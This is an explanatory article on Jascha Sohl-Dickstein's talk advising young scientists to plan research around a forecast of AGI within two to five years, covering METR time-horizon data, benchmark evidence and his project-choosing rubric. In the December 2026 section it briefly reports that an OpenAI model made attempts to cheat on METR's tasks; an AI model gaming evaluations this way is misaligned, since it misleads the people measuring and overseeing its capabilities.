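# Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's "Advice for a young investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene"

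## What is this advice, who gave it, and how was it received?

*Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene* (2025) is a talk by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. He argues that AI may outperform the best human scientists within a few years, and that young scientists should choose their projects and careers with that in mind.

Sohl-Dickstein is best known for diffusion models, the technique behind most AI image generators. He and three colleagues introduced it in 2015. The method adds noise to an image step by step until nothing of it is left and trains a neural network to undo each step. The network can then start from pure noise and arrive at a new image. A 2023 speaker biography from ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, traces his path up to that point. He worked on Mars exploration, took a PhD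 at Berkeley's centre for theoretical neuroscience in 2012, spent time at Stanford and at the teaching website Khan Academy, and then led a team at Google Brain, Google's AI research group. While at Google he helped to organise BIG-bench, a benchmark to which more than 400 researchers contributed. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring and comparing AI models.)

In a 2023 blog post on how AI might go wrong, he also proposed a "hot mess" theory that more intelligent systems tend to behave less coherently, so an advanced AI may do damage through erratic blunders rather than by steadily pursuing the wrong goal. His page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a 2026 paper on the same idea, *The Hot Mess of AI*, written with Alexander Hägele and three others.

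Sohl-Dickstein has built AI systems of the kind he is forecasting and spent years measuring them. He also works for Anthropic, which sells them. He advises using AI tools for nearly every part of research, and the tool in his examples is usually Anthropic's model, Claude.

### The title

The title plays on *Advice for a Young Investigator*, a book that the Spanish neuroanatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal first published in the 1890s. Cajal told beginners that no scientific problem is ever exhausted, and that they should not let reverence for great names keep them from attacking one. He thought discovery depended less on genius than on the will to judge independently, master the technique, and concentrate on one question for months or years. Sohl-Dickstein calls the book "very opinionated" and says no more about it. His own advice conflicts with Cajal's in at least one respect, because he expects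 AI to overtake years of patient solitary work.

The Anthropocene is a proposed geological epoch, starting around 1950, in which human activity is the main force changing the planet. Geologists divide the Earth's history by changes recorded in layers of rock, and Sohl-Dickstein mentions two that people are causing now, the sixth mass extinction and the radioactive traces of nuclear weapons tests. In August 2025 he described the proposal as still under consideration, but geologists had already rejected it. The subcommission responsible for the most recent period of the Earth's history voted against it by twelve to four in March 2024, and the International Union of Geological Sciences upheld the vote later that month. Some opponents thought 1950 was far too late a starting date because human influence goes back to the first farmers. People still use the word informally.

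The joke in "first and last days" is that the Anthropocene, which began around 1950, may already be ending, because humans may soon stop being "the primary intellects driving global change". It would have lasted about eighty years, compared with about 11,700 so far for the Holocene, the current official epoch. Sohl-Dickstein admits that he chose the idea partly because he likes the title. The idea is weak because the Anthropocene is defined by the mark humans leave in the rock, regardless of whether humans or AI do the thinking. A listener at MIT took it literally and asked whether AI would reduce human damage to the environment. He replied that he was far more confident about what AI would be able to do than about how people would use it, and that he found it hard to imagine humanity ceasing to leave a mark.

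### The talk and its versions

Sohl-Dickstein gave the talk at Harvard on 12 August 2025 and three days later at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, which has published a full transcript. On 28 September he posted a version on X as a thread of slides with speaker notes. The 41 slides for *Advice for a (young) investigator* are also public. The argument ends at slide 25. Slide 26 reads "SCRAP", and the slides after it are leftovers, including the five-part rubric for choosing research projects that he had gone through in detail at MIT.

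Sohl-Dickstein (2026) gave the talk again on 26 April 2026, in a half-hour slot at ICLR's *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop* (2026) in Rio de Janeiro. The setting was friendlier because the workshop was already about which research would still be relevant after human-level AI arrived.

Sohl-Dickstein seems never to have written this advice up as an essay, though people often call it one. In April 2026, the newest post on his blog was still *Neural network training makes beautiful fractals* (2024), which is on an unrelated topic.

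The first half of the talk is a forecast. Sohl-Dickstein shows the growth of compute (the calculation used to train or run a model), how quickly models have overtaken people on one benchmark after another, and the increasing length of the tasks that models can finish alone. He concludes that AI will be capable of scientists' intellectual work in about two to five years. The second half starts from that conclusion, under the heading "I have 2-5 years to contribute intellectually to the world", followed by "What should I do?" He tells scientists to pick projects that they can finish before a newer foundation model could do the same work in days. (Foundation models, such as Claude or GPT, are large AI models trained on broad data and usable for many tasks.) He also tells them to learn the new tools even though they are awkward, plan their careers as if they believed their own forecasts, and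 prefer the option with the biggest upside to the one that looks safe. He offers the rubric and a list of fields he likes, from AI safety to government policy. Throughout, he insists that AI's course is still open and that individuals have a great deal of influence over it.

### What counts as AGI

The forecast is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term the talk uses loosely. AGI usually means AI that does intellectual tasks at least as well as people, but the talk's abstract uses a stricter definition, AI that outperforms the best humans on all intellectual tasks.

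Sohl-Dickstein thinks the definition of AGI hardly matters, and he uses the early history of flight to explain why. In 1901 a machine glided 100 metres. In 1903 one flew under power for 59 seconds in a straight line and crashed. By 1905 one had flown for 38 minutes under full control. People could have argued about which was the first real flying machine, but nobody cares today. He expects the same of AGI. For a while it will be debatable whether a machine can do some piece of human thinking, and soon afterwards it will be obvious that it can.

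This is probably right about how the matter will look in hindsight, but it helps much less with the decisions he is asking people to make, because they have to make them while the cases are still borderline. If in three years AI matches a typical competent researcher but not the best ones, a gifted student would still have a familiar kind of research career, at least for a time, which she would not have if AI were better than everyone at everything. Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote a 2023 paper, *Levels of AGI*, that grades systems from "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult) up to "superhuman" (better than every human), but in the talk he moves between these grades without saying so.

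He gave his most usable definition of what AI will be able to do late in the MIT session, when someone asked whether it would answer all the big questions of science. He said some things would probably remain beyond it, but his listeners should expect it to manage "anything you can do sitting in front of your computer" or with a paper notebook. That covers all of a theorist's job but only part of an experimentalist's. Cajal, for example, spent much of his life staining slices of brain tissue and looking at them through a microscope. By this definition, AI would be able to do his reasoning about the slices but not the staining.

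### Reactions

Sohl-Dickstein says that the talk draws "diverse and strong reactions". At MIT he asked the audience to call out whenever he said something they didn't believe, and they did. One listener doubted that good benchmark scores meant real usefulness. Another pointed out that a curve which is about to flatten looks just like an exponential in its early stretch. Others let the forecast pass and asked about its consequences: who would pay for a basic income, and what he planned to do with himself once a machine could do his research. (He worries about that too, he said, and has no good answer.)

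Few people seem to have replied in public under their own names. Someone posted the slides to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, at the end of September 2025. A copy of the page made on frontpage about an hour later has one comment. The pseudonymous commenter accepts that text processing will soon be hard to keep up with, but suggests moving to a field where AI improves more slowly, such as robotics, instead of trying to stay ahead of general-purpose language models.

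The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made the fullest case on the other side, though he was not replying to Sohl-Dickstein. His July 2026 keynote to machine learning researchers, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), addressed the same anxiety and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He expects AI to amplify what people can do rather than replace them, which would make this the best time to build skills.

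On 4 August 2025, a week before the Harvard seminar, a recipient of the announcement forwarded it to Sohl-Dickstein with the comment "What a bat-shit crazy abstract..." He put the email on a slide in the talk, with the sender's name blacked out, and used it to introduce the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can voice without losing their standing. He took the email as a sign that AGI still lay outside the window, or at least that calling it crazy was still perfectly acceptable, but he argues that the window is moving.

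To show this, he quotes three well-known people. Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, called the competition for AGI "of fundamental geopolitical importance". Barack Obama compared AI with the mobile phone and said that it "will be more impactful" and would come faster. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year, match the smartest humans in three to five years, and be "smarter than all of us combined" in six. Sohl-Dickstein adds that *The Economist* has written about the economics of superintelligence and that *The New York Times* ran an opinion piece headed "The Government Knows AGI is Coming". He told the MIT audience that respected people say these things and are still respected.

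This is fair as a point about what scientists can say without looking foolish. A scientist who privately finds the forecast plausible has less to fear than she thought. Sohl-Dickstein says the main purpose of the talk may be to give people "permission to take this stuff seriously", and the quotations serve that purpose.

They are very weak evidence that the forecast is true. An idea can become respectable because the evidence for it has grown, or because the money and the press coverage have, and from the outside the two look much alike. Prominent endorsements would count for more if the endorsers knew something that the audience did not and had learned it independently of one another. None of these three does AI research, and their picture of it very likely comes from the same handful of companies. Two of them have ties to Anthropic itself. Schmidt invested in it in 2021, and Sunak became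 an adviser to it in October 2025, two months after the MIT talk. (The hostile email is no better as evidence in the other direction. It contains no argument.)

The quotations are also weaker claims than their place in the talk suggests. Sunak's is about rivalry between states and Obama's is about the size and speed of the change. Neither, as Sohl-Dickstein quotes it, gives a date for AGI. Only Schmidt makes a checkable forecast, and the deadline for its first part, about software engineers, has now passed. Sohl-Dickstein called the forecast "more aggressive even than me" at the time, and he was right to distance himself from it. Narayanan reported in his July 2026 keynote that AI was not replacing software engineers. He said it was speeding up the writing and debugging of code, but estimated that this had only ever been about a third of the job. He added that the rest, such as working out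 what customers need and taking responsibility for what gets released, was if anything growing. Schmidt's predicted date for AGI, between 2028 and 2030, has not yet arrived.

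## Why does he expect AI to match scientists within a few years?

On his slides, Sohl-Dickstein gives "2-5 years" as the consensus timeline in San Francisco's AI labs. Counted from August 2025, that puts AGI between the summer of 2027 and the summer of 2030. He takes this figure from the people around him rather than deriving it himself, then shows why they might be right. Some of what he shows is strong evidence, and some is closer to background.

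### The brain and the benchmarks

The comparison with the brain is scene-setting. Sohl-Dickstein supposes that every synapse performs one operation per millisecond and works out how many that makes over a lifetime. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and eighty years is about 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds. On the lower count of synapses,

10¹⁴ synapses × 10³ operations per second × 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds = 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations,

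and on the higher count ten times as many. He settles on 10²⁷, slightly more than the largest training run up to that point.

The estimate depends almost entirely on the one-per-millisecond assumption. Neurons fire far less often, perhaps once a second on average. If only those signals count, the total drops a thousandfold, to 10²⁴. GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took more than ten times that much compute to train, and it was no substitute for a good scientist. Sohl-Dickstein himself says that brain-scale compute is not sufficient for human-level intelligence and probably not necessary. His estimate is a fair response to someone who thinks computers are still far too small, but it can't be used to predict when AI will match scientists.

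One listener suggested multiplying the figure by billions to account for all the years of evolution and all the people alive. Sohl-Dickstein replied that evolution can only pass on what fits in the genome, which compresses to 700 megabytes, and that at most a few hundred megabytes of that concern the brain's development. That is a small amount of information, but even a small amount can take a very long search to find.

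The speed at which models have overtaken people on benchmarks is better evidence. Models took 17 years, until 2015, to reach human level on benchmarks from 1998, but only about four years on benchmarks from 2019. He also cites GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that PhDs wrote and revised over several rounds of review. In 2023 models did little better than guessing on it. At MIT he said they took about two and a half years to decisively beat PhD students in the students' own fields, while in the thread he said one and a half.

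A well-known researcher argued that models get such scores because test questions leak into their training data and they remember the answers. Sohl-Dickstein replies by citing a study by Hugh Zhang and colleagues, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They wrote over a thousand new problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. If models had only memorised GSM8K, their scores should have collapsed on the new problems. The worst drop was about 8 percentage points (13 in the study's first draft), and the leading models hardly dropped at all. So leakage was real, but minor for the best models. However, the study covers only school arithmetic, so it doesn't rule out leakage of GPQA questions.

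The International Mathematical Olympiad avoids that problem because its questions are new every year. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six, enough for a gold medal, and the contest's president called the AI solutions "astonishing in many respects". An MIT listener pointed out that both systems had failed on the same problem. Sohl-Dickstein had no explanation and wondered whether the human contestants had failed on it too, as nearly all of them had.

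Even so, somebody already knew the answer to each of these questions, and scientists mostly work on questions nobody has answered. Sohl-Dickstein told the listener who doubted the scores' practical worth that his main argument was "on vibes". He added that anyone who insists something is missing but can't measure it has a heavy burden of proof. That is reasonable, but people have since got better at measuring what is missing.

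### The time-horizon chart

He finds one chart especially compelling. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software and research tasks and then set models the same tasks. For each model they fitted a curve that gives its chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

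P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length *t* at which its chance of success is one half. Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

Sohl-Dickstein extends the line and estimates that a model will be able to do a full day's work, with a 50% chance of success, in early 2027. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Eight hours is 9.6 times as long, or 3.3 doublings. These would take 23 months, until January 2027, which matches his estimate. He gives 2028 as the date for a higher success rate.

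He says the model would then be doing a full day of "intellectual labor", which is too generous. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading the chart this way. The people METR timed were new to each project, like a new hire or a freelancer, so a task that took them eight hours would take less time for someone who knew the project. The tasks are nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. When METR's researchers judged the work as a whole instead of checking it automatically, the models did substantially worse. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. The horizons there also grew exponentially, but from very different starting points.

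Straight lines on this chart can also mislead because gains that look equal can differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the earlier growth was thus easier to achieve, but the best models had passed that range by 2025, so the finding does little to discount their gains since then.

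The MIT listener who thought the curve might be about to flatten gave early COVID cases as an example. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that the growth has to stop eventually, since even the region of space we can reach grows only with the cube of time. He cares more about whether it stops before or after AI reaches the human level, and he thinks resources such as energy are very far from running out. That only partly answers the objection, because progress can also stall when a training method reaches its limits, even if energy is plentiful. METR has seen no slowdown so far.

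### What the insiders and the surveys say

Sohl-Dickstein also treats his colleagues' opinion as evidence. He says that if you show people in biotech, where his wife works, a graph of falling cancer death rates and ask whether it means the end of cancer, they immediately list reasons why ending cancer is harder than the graph suggests. But he says people at the leading AI labs look at their own graphs and see no obvious obstacle.

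The contrast is some evidence for the forecast, because biotech workers also have reasons to be optimistic. But AI lab staff are a biased sample. Someone who thought in 2022 that the approach was a dead end probably wouldn't have applied for the job, and many staff hold shares that are worth more if the forecast is right. They also know things that outsiders don't, such as how unreleased models perform, so it would be a mistake to ignore them.

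In January 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave different timelines at Davos. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), Amodei found it very hard to see how AI at the level of a Nobel laureate could take more than a few years. Hassabis gave a 50% chance of AI with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade, which implies roughly even odds for Sohl-Dickstein's timeline. He thought natural science would be harder to automate than code or mathematics, because checking a chemical compound or a prediction in physics may require an experiment. He also doubted that AI could yet come up with the right question.

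Outside the labs, expert opinion is much more cautious. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier it had been 2060, and Sohl-Dickstein's slide shows this 13-year drop. (At MIT he quoted the dates from memory as about 2065 and 2045.) Grace and her colleagues also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the median answer was 2116.

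Those two answers are inconsistent. Machines that beat people at every task could do every job, yet the researchers expected machines to reach the second milestone 69 years after the first. The dates therefore deserve little trust. The change between surveys is more reliable because the question stayed the same, and it supports Sohl-Dickstein's claim that experts keep shortening their timelines. But it doesn't support his forecast of 2027 to 2030, to which the median researcher gave odds of not much more than one in ten. Sohl-Dickstein guessed that a 2025 survey would have pointed to the early 2030s.

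### Learning on the job

Other listeners at MIT asked about things that people do easily and machines don't. One observed that AI had made little visible difference to the physical world. Sohl-Dickstein suggested going to San Francisco to ride in a Waymo, a driverless taxi, and said the company was expanding slowly because it feared rare accidents. That answers the objection for cars, but not for robots in general or for laboratory work. Another listener said that a teenager learns to drive in about thirty hours, while a self-driving car needs millions of hours of data. He conceded that training is much less efficient than human learning, but thought that "it kind of doesn't matter if it works".

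It matters a lot if the job keeps changing. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, builds an argument on this in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He points out that AI companies spend heavily on practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. The training rewards the model when its result passes a check. People don't have to rehearse each piece of software before they start work. Patel argues that this spending would be pointless if models could soon learn as people do, and that AGI is not close if they can't.

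Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist who spent part of her time deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel answers that nobody will build a training programme for one lab's way of preparing slides, then another for the next small task, and so on through the hundred things she does in a day. He expects AGI in a decade or two, and human-level learning on the job in perhaps five to ten years.

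The part about spending is weaker than it looks, because a company could believe that it will have AGI in three years and still teach its current model Excel, which customers will pay for now. The more serious reply is that AI might speed up the research that solves the learning problem. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* suggests that once models do nearly all the coding and help to analyse experiments, five to fifteen years of remaining work might shrink to one to three. Patel finds it implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century.

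The forecast depends heavily on whether today's training can teach AI research. It may well be able to, since a computer can check whether a new model scores better than the old one. Results in biology are harder to check this way. If Patel's critics are right, AI will get good at improving AI before it gets good at recognising the macrophage, and a theorist at MIT should worry sooner than the biologist.

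### How the forecast stood in December 2026

The deadline for the main forecast is still between eight months and nearly four years away, but several of its smaller predictions can now be checked. The clearest case is the time horizon, which has grown much faster than Sohl-Dickstein's trend line. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, guessed that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra thought this guess was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The Decoder then reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with the time horizon doubling every 3.6 months. The last column of the table shows what the time horizon would have been if it had doubled every seven months.

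| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | On the seven-month trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes | (starting point) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours | 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 3.3 hours |
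| GPT-6 Astra | by November 2026 | about a working week | 6.7 hours |

AI reached the eight-hour mark about a year early, though the exact figures are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's January 2026 task set included 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. eWeek (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours if its attempts to cheat counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The trend is much more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but a horizon of a forty-hour week overstated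 by that much would still be 17 hours.

His prediction about mathematics also came true. At MIT he thought it likely that models would solve open problems within about six months, and in the thread he offered to bet that it would happen within the year. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI had solved one of Paul Erdős's minor open problems, number 728, more or less autonomously. In May an internal OpenAI model settled a much more important one by disproving Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

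Progress on actual research work has also been fast, but from a lower base. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that the company's agents had completed, unaided, 46% of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that the agents failed at 75% of the jobs that involved writing code to run trained models.

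GPT-6 Astra has even odds of completing a METR test task that takes a person a week, while OpenAI's agents succeed 46% of the time on real tasks that take an afternoon. That is more than a tenfold difference in task length. At a doubling every 3.6 months, a tenfold gain takes about a year, so AI's performance on real research may be only a year behind its performance on tests. A lag of that size would still leave ample time for Sohl-Dickstein's prediction to come true. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026).

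AI may be improving more slowly at some kinds of work, which would weaken his forecast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported METR's first results on tasks that call for judgment. One task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sohl-Dickstein had asked his doubters for this sort of measurement.

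Reliability is the other weak spot. One MIT listener had noticed that models could be surprisingly good on obscure topics and then suddenly lapse in logic, and feared that knowledge built on such gaps wouldn't add up to anything. If each step of an argument has a 97% chance of being right, the chance that twenty steps are all right is only 54%, unless someone catches the mistakes. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the test is practical, and that people already rely on models heavily. The growth in time horizons supports him, since a long task is a long chain of steps, and a model that finishes it must be avoiding errors or repairing them.

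Those horizons are for a 50% success rate, though, and much scientific work needs higher reliability. At an 80% success rate, METR finds shorter horizons but a very similar trend. It expects the same at 99% but has not measured it, because that would take many more tasks.

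## How does he tell scientists to choose a project?

Sohl-Dickstein's first rule is that a project has to take less time than AI needs to improve substantially. Otherwise, someone who starts later with a newer model will do it better and faster. He most wants his listeners to avoid working very hard for two years on something they could have done in three days if they had waited two years to start.

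### When waiting pays

He gives no formula, but a simple one captures the idea. Suppose a project takes *T* months with today's AI, and AI doubles the speed of research every *d* months. A scientist who waits *w* months, and then works with whatever AI is available at that point, finishes after

total = *w* + *T* × 2^(−*w*/*d*) months.

The first term grows as she waits and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero shows that waiting helps only if *T* is greater than *d*/ln 2, or about 1.44 *d*. For any longer project, the best plan leaves exactly *d*/ln 2 months of work when she stops waiting.

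If a project would take two years starting now, and the doubling time is seven months, as in METR's original trend, a scientist finishes soonest by waiting almost 9 months and then working for 10. She is done in month 19 instead of month 24. She could also wait 21 months, do the project in three, and still finish in month 24.

That trend is for the length of tasks, though, and a model that can handle tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily make research go twice as fast. His own example implies much quicker progress. Going from two years to three days is a speed-up of about 240 times, or eight doublings in 24 months, which is one every three months. (Taken literally, his example saves no calendar time. Two years of waiting and three days of work end three days later than two years of work. It saves two years of effort.)

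Astronomers at the University of Arizona had already done this calculation for computers. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (December 1999), Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. They found that if a calculation would take more than 26 months, researchers should wait for a better machine. A 41-month calculation would finish about three months sooner if they started it a year later on a faster machine. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the exercise and adds that Moore's law is an extrapolation and will fail at some point, a warning that applies equally to AI.

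The astronomers' version also shows a weakness in the argument. They bought one computer and kept it until the calculation was done, whereas a scientist using AI can switch to a better model as soon as it comes out. If her speed keeps doubling while she works, then by month *t* she has done (*d*/ln 2)(2^(*t*/*d*) − 1) months' worth of work at today's pace. The last column of the table shows when she reaches 24 months' worth.

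| Research speed doubles every | Waiting pays for projects longer than | Best wait for a 24-month project | Finish after waiting | Finish if she starts now and keeps upgrading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 4 months | 7 months | month 12 | month 8 |
| 7 months | 10 months | 9 months | month 19 | month 12 |
| 18 months | 26 months | none | month 24 | month 17 |

If upgrades are free, waiting never helps her finish sooner. It only saves effort, which is useful if she can spend the time on something better.

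The formula also assumes that AI speeds up the whole project. If half of the two years goes on growing cell cultures, which AI can't speed up, the best wait at the seven-month rate drops to under two months even without upgrades, and waiting that long saves her only about five days. The formula also leaves out what she learns by doing the work and what other people build on her early results. In AI research, newer models get built only because some researchers start work without waiting for them.

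The argument is little help in deciding when to start a project. It is better for identifying projects to drop, which are those whose whole value lies in a result that AI will soon produce easily. AI progress has overtaken Sohl-Dickstein's own work. Other researchers published claims of superhuman performance on parts of BIG-bench before he and his fellow organisers had published the paper introducing it.

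### The bitter lesson

His second rule comes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit more computation eventually win "by a large margin". Researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then stalls, and cruder methods using far more computation overtake these programs. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. Sutton thinks researchers miss this because they plan as if computing power were fixed, although it grows enormously over "a slightly longer time than a typical research project".

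Sohl-Dickstein tells scientists to avoid problems that scale alone will solve, and to build things that get better as computation and machine intelligence grow. His example is image recognition, where people at top universities spent entire careers designing by hand the features a program should look for, such as particular patterns of edges. Then larger networks trained on more data learned better features by themselves, and he says none of that earlier work is relevant today.

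That is a little too harsh. Sutton notes that modern vision networks keep the idea of convolution, which means applying the same small filter at every position in an image. People came up with that idea, and it survived because it works better with scale. The two rules are easier to apply in hindsight. In 1995 it would have been hard to tell which clever ideas about vision would keep helping as scale increased.

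### Using the tools

He tells scientists to force themselves to use AI, even though it is awkward and hard to learn to use well. He compares it to the first cars, which were awkward but still beat horse-drawn carriages. He recommends AI for brainstorming, feedback on writing, code and analysis, and now has Claude make his plots.

He finds that getting good work from a language model is surprisingly similar to getting it from a graduate student. Both need a clearly defined task, described at the right level of detail. In August 2025 he found Claude incompetent in many ways, brilliant in others, and very eager. He therefore thinks that running a lab is good practice for prompting a model, and vice versa.

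Later figures from OpenAI fit the advice to keep tasks well defined and small. Its agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks but only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rate for the longer tasks had been 13% in March, so the right size of task is growing quickly. Models differ from students in how they improve, however. A supervisor puts up with a student's poor first year because the student will remember what they learned, whereas a model improves when its maker releases a new version, regardless of what the scientist has taught it.

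### The rubric, applied

Sohl-Dickstein also offers five tests that he uses on his own projects, and says AGI is only part of the reason for them. An invented case shows how they work. A doctoral student in ecology wants to spend two years writing software that identifies rainforest birds from sound recordings, and plans to work out by hand which features of each call the program should detect.

Sohl-Dickstein tells scientists to consider positive impact first, by asking how much good a project would do if it worked flawlessly and whether that will still be true when they finish. Small projects are fine if they are steps towards something larger. A two-year project to let conservationists track rare species cheaply would pass this test, although they may have other ways of doing that by the time it is finished.

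Suppose a researcher plans to write software that analyzes forest recordings using hand-picked features. This fails the bitter lesson, because a general model with more data will beat those features. But the recordings would stay valuable, because no amount of computation can recover what a forest sounded like before it was logged. Sohl-Dickstein puts foundational datasets and experiments that are hard to repeat among the safest kinds of work, along with setting the questions and standard practices that later researchers adopt. The researcher should make the recordings the project and leave the software to whichever model is best in two years.

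Opportunity cost includes the time and effort the project would take, how much of that work she could reuse if it failed, and how soon she would see a first sign of success or failure. With one recorder, she could find out in a week whether the rain drowns out the birds.

A scientist's comparative advantage might be a research permit and good relations with the local field station. Sohl-Dickstein is "super suspicious" of people who think their advantage is a new idea, because he thinks the idea is almost never new and the execution is what matters.

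He thinks academics neglect the last test, redundancy, the most. If everyone she tells agrees at once that her project is a good one, ten other groups are probably already doing it. He argues that even if she publishes first, she has wasted her time, because the world would have had the result anyway. Bird-identification software looks crowded by this standard, unlike recordings of her particular forest. He overstates the waste, because a second group that independently reaches the same answer gives everyone more reason to believe it, though this hardly justifies an eleventh group.

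### Weird, but fast

Finally, he says that "people never go weird enough" when choosing projects. Scientists are judged by their best few projects, so he thinks they should accept a lower chance of success in return for a much bigger result. The ideal project is one whose importance they can explain clearly, but which makes people look at them oddly for the first few minutes.

His forecast weakens his case for long shots unless each attempt also gets quicker, because a short horizon leaves time for fewer attempts. Suppose an odd project takes a year and has a one-in-ten chance of working. The chance of at least one success is 96% over a thirty-year career, but 41% over five years (the long end of his timeline) and 19% over two. AI tools may make attempts quicker. His advice to "derisk early and often" would help too, since a scientist who finds out in a month that an idea is hopeless can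 move on to another.

His advice to choose weird projects is also in tension with his dislike of slow, open-ended exploration, a conclusion he calls "horrifying" but probably true. A scientist can follow both pieces of advice by pursuing an unusual idea quickly and with focus. But people often come up with unusual ideas while exploring a subject with no deadline.

He also recommends fairly large collaborations, because they can move fast, and warns against problems that other people already find attractive. These two recommendations can conflict, because it is hard to recruit a large team for an idea that sounds odd. His own diffusion paper, which borrowed its central idea from thermodynamics, meets his tests for weirdness and for improving with scale, but it would have done badly on team size because it had only four authors. Several years passed before diffusion models became good image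 generators.

### Six areas he likes

Sohl-Dickstein calls his list of promising areas "massively incomplete" and suspects that it leaves out the most important ones.

- AI for science, such as modelling the inside of a fusion reactor, the weather or large groups of neurons. He expects better scientific understanding to be almost purely good.
- Science on AI models. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, is in effect neuroscience on AI and still very primitive. He thinks physicists, psychologists and economists could study models too.
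- Safety research, because the field is tiny for its importance and has not yet settled its basic questions.
- Measuring and predicting what AI can do. He singles out the behaviour of many interacting AI agents as under-researched.
- Access and fairness, because he expects AI to increase inequality massively by default. The topic is caught up in the culture war, so it needs people who can stay pragmatic in a toxic setting. Making AI easier to use also counts.
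- Policy and government, which badly need technical people and seldom get them, because the work is stressful and pays less. Anyone willing to do it can have great influence.

Many in his MIT audience studied brains, and one of them asked what all this meant for neuroscience. He answered, "selfishly" by his own admission, that neuroscientists should study AI models, because they already know how to investigate a thinking system and can inspect every part of a model. Another listener objected that if every neuroscientist did this, nobody would find out how the brain learns so efficiently. He replied that a leading model already uses less energy per word than a whole person, though more than a brain alone, and that research on making models more efficient was fascinating too.

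That deals with energy but not with learning. Researchers still don't know how a child learns so much from so little data, and finding out might help AI as well. His advice is good for some neuroscientists, but the redundancy test also counts against a mass migration, because the more of them follow it, the less each newcomer adds.

### The list a year later

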